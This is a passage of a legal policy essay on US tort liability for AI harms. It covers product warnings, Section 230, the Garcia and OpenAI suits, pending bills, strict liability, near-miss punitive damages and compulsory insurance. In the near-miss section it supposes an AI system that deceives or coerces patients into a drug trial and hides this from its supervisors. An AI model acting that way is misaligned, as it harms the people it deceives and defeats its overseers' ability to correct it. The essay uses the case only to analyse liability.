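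She could also claim that the warning was inadequate. Sellers must warn of dangers that aren't obvious, and most courts ask whether the warning was reasonable. A general warning about mistakes is probably too vague for a risk of liver failure. A message next to the dose, telling her to check the package, would cost almost nothing, so this may be her best claim if a safer design was too expensive.

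The company would argue that she would have ignored a better warning. Some courts help plaintiffs by presuming that people follow adequate warnings. The duty to warn can continue after release. If complaints show that the model often overstates doses, the company may have to tell its existing users. But it can't rely on a warning alone if a safer design was reasonable.

### Free speech and Section 230

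An AI company may have a First Amendment defense even if its product is defective. The First Amendment limits tort suits because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power against the speaker. A developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, or speech that users have a right to receive. A plaintiff can reply that no person chose the words or meant anything by them.

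Even if the answers are speech, they are not fully protected, since people can still sue for defamation and fraud. In the painkiller case, the company would cite *Winter* and compare its chatbot to the mushroom book. The woman would reply that her complaint is about a missing database check, which is a feature of the software and not an idea.

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. When Congress wrote it, it had in mind websites that host other people's posts. A company loses the protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A developer looks at least partly responsible for dosing advice that its chatbot composes, but has a much stronger defense if the chatbot reproduces a forum post word for word with a link. Most answers fall between these cases, because the model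 writes new sentences but learned to do so from other people's text.

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what Section 230 protects. His remark was not a ruling, and *Navigating AI liability* describes the statute's application to AI harms as uncertain.

A public nuisance claim does not depend on whether an AI system is a product or has a defect. States and cities bring most of these claims, and they have to show an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a highway or clean water. Governments have sued opioid and lead paint companies this way, with mixed results. A state might try such a claim against a developer whose model helped attackers disable a regional water system, but a single overdose would not qualify.

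### *Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, produced the first ruling on whether a chatbot built on a large language model is a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

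The ruling only let the claims proceed. It came from a federal trial court applying Florida law, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the parties settled before any higher court could review it. Conway's distinction would also be awkward to apply to the painkiller case, because a missing database check is part of the design while the wrong dose is information.

Courts have disagreed about other software too. In 2023 a federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms, including endless feeds. In similar cases that year, a California state judge refused to treat the platforms as products but let negligence claims continue. One reason was that users don't all experience a platform in the same way. This is even more true of a chatbot. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product, but Ramakrishnan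 wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

Many of the newer suits are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California in August 2025. OpenAI responded in November that it had tested GPT-4o, the model involved, for effects on users' mental health before release, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Raine already had a mental illness, which bears on whether the model caused his death. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California on one day that month.

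More claims followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reported a parent's suit in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

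All of these reports concern filings, so they are evidence of what plaintiffs' lawyers think they can prove rather than of what courts will accept. Some of the allegations may even help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is not a product. For example, the parents in the epilepsy suit accuse ChatGPT of effectively practicing medicine without a license, and courts class medical practice as a service.

OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A court could accept either argument without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

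### Bills in Congress and the states

A statute could settle whether an AI system is a product faster than the courts could. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers under products liability principles. Opponents say the Act could stifle innovation and unclear liability could deter startups, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Supporters reply that companies can evade responsibility under current law, and that liability would make them consider safety while designing a system.

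Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists the act as a proposal. Like any pending bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Senate negotiators worked on a different plan in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A broadly worded override could also remove injured people's claims under state tort law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

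States can act without Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which covers cases like *Garcia* but not most other uses of AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written a broader model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which would designate frontier AI models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective. The bill would make the most difference in states like Ohio and Tennessee, where judges have the least freedom to count software as a product under the current definition.

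## Can tort liability make frontier AI developers careful enough?

A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a financial reason to prevent it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey base their argument in the primer on this incentive. Taking care makes an accident less likely, and if one happens anyway, a court is less likely to find the developer negligent. They also expect good practice to spread as the procedures that careful companies publish become the custom against which courts judge other developers.

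The authors admit that tort liability can leave developers too cautious or not cautious enough. Because the law is uncertain, one company may hold back a useful model for fear of lawsuits, while another ignores a danger because it doubts that any court would hold it liable. A developer may also dismiss a serious risk because of its idiosyncratic views. An executive who is sure that no model could help anyone build a bioweapon won't spend money to prevent that, however large the possible damages.

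Competition can make this worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose five companies could each release a model with a 1% chance of disaster, and their estimates of that chance range from 0.1% to 2%. The company with the 0.1% estimate will be the most eager to release and will spend the least on safety.

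### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm (all figures are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $500 million better off on average and the company $400 million worse off. If the company considers only its own finances, it won't take the precaution.

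At the same odds, the precaution would pay for itself only if the company was worth at least $50 billion. The leading developers are worth more than that, but the damages from a bad enough disaster would exceed their assets too. Much of their value also depends on what investors expect them to earn, and it could collapse after a catastrophe, when victims would be seeking compensation.

Courts may not even make the company pay as much as it can. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Other harms, such as election interference, rarely cause an injury that anyone can sue over.

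Legislation could fix some of these problems. Smith and his coauthors suggest statutes that say more clearly when a developer or someone else is liable, and minimum safety requirements for AI development that poses especially significant risks to national security or the public. A safety requirement applies before anyone is hurt, so it would bind both the $10 billion company and the skeptical executive. Congress could also replace the states' different liability rules with one federal rule, which no state court can do. That would make liability more predictable, though a weak federal rule would lower the standard everywhere.

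### How much should depend on liability?

Ramakrishnan had already written about these limits in May 2024 with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit. Smith was not an author. The three want tort law to fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI, and to support regulation afterwards. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

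Smith and his coauthors still see advantages in tort law. Courts judge cases after the harm, so nobody has to predict the technology years ahead, and companies would find it harder to lobby courts in fifty states than a single agency. Damages also add to the cost of breaking a safety rule, which helps when regulators have trouble detecting violations. And because obeying the rules doesn't normally guarantee a win in court, companies have a reason to do more than the rules require. They are therefore wary of statutes that would protect every developer that complies with regulations, since these could keep safety practices from improving while the field is still young.

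Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because plaintiffs may later use the company's records against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count such work as evidence of care. Kierans and colleagues propose comprehensive safety documentation, based partly on liability rules for nuclear energy and aviation software. If the law required this documentation, a company could no longer protect itself by not looking for problems.

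The law professor Gabriel Weil disagreed about the role of liability, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the basic problem is that developers create risks for other people and don't pay for them. A tax can solve this problem for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant, however. Weil thinks that with AI, it is hard to estimate how much risk a company's decision adds, but easier to trace an injury back to a model. His claim about tracing is plausible for a chatbot's advice to a patient, but less plausible for a fraud whose victim never learns that AI was involved.

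Weil favors strict liability because negligence law only requires well-established precautions. A company that invents a better precaution gains little in court under negligence law, but under strict liability it saves money on every accident it prevents. Under strict liability, courts would also no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

The main economic objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose a model gives the public $3 billion in benefits and causes $1 billion in expected harm, but earns its developer only $500 million. Under strict liability the developer would not release it, even though society would gain if it did. Weil replies that the government should subsidize the benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on others. That is right in principle, but it works only if the subsidy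 goes to the right models, and a government that struggles to write good safety rules may also struggle to choose them.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from dynamite blasting and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbor's pet tiger. Both can claim compensation even if the blaster or the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions. Under the current Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Many courts also consider how valuable the activity is to the community.

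The primer has a short chapter on this doctrine, but its key findings don't mention it. They advise developers that due care will reduce their liability, which is good advice under negligence law. Under strict liability, care would reduce a developer's liability only by preventing accidents.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, since only a few companies develop it and the risks might become unusually large, for instance if models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. But courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of such activities. They also tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, for example, but the dynamite's manufacturer usually isn't. A developer that posts a model's weights online could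 use this argument more easily than one that runs the model on its own servers and so still controls it.

A plaintiff would also have to deal with *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. AI developers would argue that ordinary care can also prevent harm from their models. Weil would answer that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a serious risk remains however careful the developer is. This seems the strongest argument for applying the doctrine, and developers' public warnings about their technology would help a plaintiff make it.

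*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that state legislatures could overcome judges' reluctance by telling courts to apply strict liability in specified AI cases. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) raises the possibility that courts could extend employers' liability for their employees' torts to AI agents that act for a user or designer. The business that deployed the agent might then have to pay even if it had supervised the agent carefully.

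### Damages for a near miss

Strict liability alone doesn't help with the $10 billion company, which still can't pay for a $100 billion disaster. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

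State courts or legislatures could relax the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil suggests, but they can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. Weil probably underestimates this obstacle. The punitive award in his example is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that would include almost everyone threatened by the catastrophe Weil imagines.

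The jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that didn't happen. If the true risk was 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. But a regulator who requires a safety test doesn't need such an exact estimate, and jurors who have just heard from a hundred injured patients may overestimate the danger.

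Under Weil's method, the $10 billion company would pay a $1 billion award if its model had a revealing accident before any disaster. With a 40% chance of such an accident, the company's expected loss would rise from $100 million to $500 million, just enough to justify a $500 million precaution that prevented both the accident and the disaster. With a 10% chance, the expected loss would be only $200 million, and the company would still skip the precaution.

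Weil concedes that the method works badly if such warnings are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes. Chen and colleagues find something similar in an economic model of AI-powered products. Making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society, which supports Weil. But liability can't achieve full efficiency when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and regulation can do better. This makes sense, because such research may not reduce the ordinary claims against a company at all.

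### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Suppose the $10 billion company had to insure against the other $90 billion of possible harm. At a 1% risk, a fair premium would be $900 million. If the insurer waived the premium for a company that took the $500 million precaution, the company would take it. With insurance, someone other than the optimistic executive also judges the risk, and the company pays before anyone is hurt.

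Weil admits that this is partly regulation, since a developer couldn't deploy its model without buying a policy or raising enough capital to cover itself. He also wants legislation to set the liability rules early, so he is closer to van der Merwe and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest.

Finding an insurer is difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to cover risks so large and uncertain. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this problem for nuclear power by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and limiting their liability. Weil rejects this as a model for AI because the public bears the losses above the limit, and he most wants developers to prevent those losses.

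Strict liability could also make insurance an expensive way to compensate people. The ALI Adviser's summary of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* criticizes the standard case for strict liability for ignoring this cost. A victim's health insurer can pay the hospital bill, while a developer's liability insurer may first pay lawyers to dispute what caused the injury. This objection is good for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, where prevention matters far more than the cost of handling claims.

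Insurers see a role for themselves in preventing harm. At a RAND panel in October 2024, participants said insurers could use their prices to reward documentation, testing and monitoring. One of the four speakers was a vice president of an insurance trade association. Participants disagreed about whether courts or regulators were better placed to deal with AI. Judges often lack technical expertise, but participants doubted that Congress would move quickly.

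### What policymakers have done since

In RAND's later *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed a larger group of 24 U.S. experts in three rounds on 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures and grew more skeptical about feasibility over the three rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions as the least.

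This counts somewhat against the primer's proposal of minimum safety requirements, but it fits the authors' hope that voluntary standards will shape what courts expect. However, the experts answered in January and February 2025, before most of the current federal bills existed, and a measure can score badly because Congress seems unlikely to pass it rather than because it wouldn't work.

Smith has since worked on the security of AI models. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* lists him as one of seven co-authors of *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (October 2025). Even Weil thinks liability may fall short on security, because a company may be unable to keep out a hostile government's hackers however much it would owe after a theft, so he suggests some regulation and direct government help.

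The American Law Institute's project on AI liability may have more influence on judges. Mark Geistfeld, one of its two reporters, said in 2024 that there were not yet enough court decisions to restate, so the institute is writing principles instead. They will focus on bodily injury and property damage, which leaves out many frauds and other purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan, the other reporter, defends negligence as the main basis for tort law on AI models. The project therefore seems unlikely to adopt Weil's whole program, though the reporters don't have the final say.

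The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence-type claims. It was still pending when RAND published the liability report, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats both this proposal and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their cases. The revised directive passed and explicitly covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Europeans will therefore have clearer rights against the makers of defective AI than most Americans, but negligence claims will still depend on each country's law.

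Congress has spent more time on whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a narrower attempt with a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

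Whether a federal statute overrides state tort law depends heavily on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding any state "law or regulation" on boat safety standards did not block common-law injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices did block such claims. Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so it would have had a good chance of surviving the June draft, but a state statute imposing strict liability on frontier developers probably would not have.

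By the time the sponsors introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, they had limited its override of state law to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to Rep. Trahan's office. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The bill could still override a state version of Weil's proposal, which mainly concerns catastrophic risk.

The Senate draft that negotiators discussed in September went further. Stan reported that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let companies go to court to challenge a federal decision to block a model. The senators had published no text before the talks stalled, so it was unclear whether injured people could sue a developer that violated the new duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the law also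 overrode state tort claims, victims of a catastrophe would have fewer rights than they have now.
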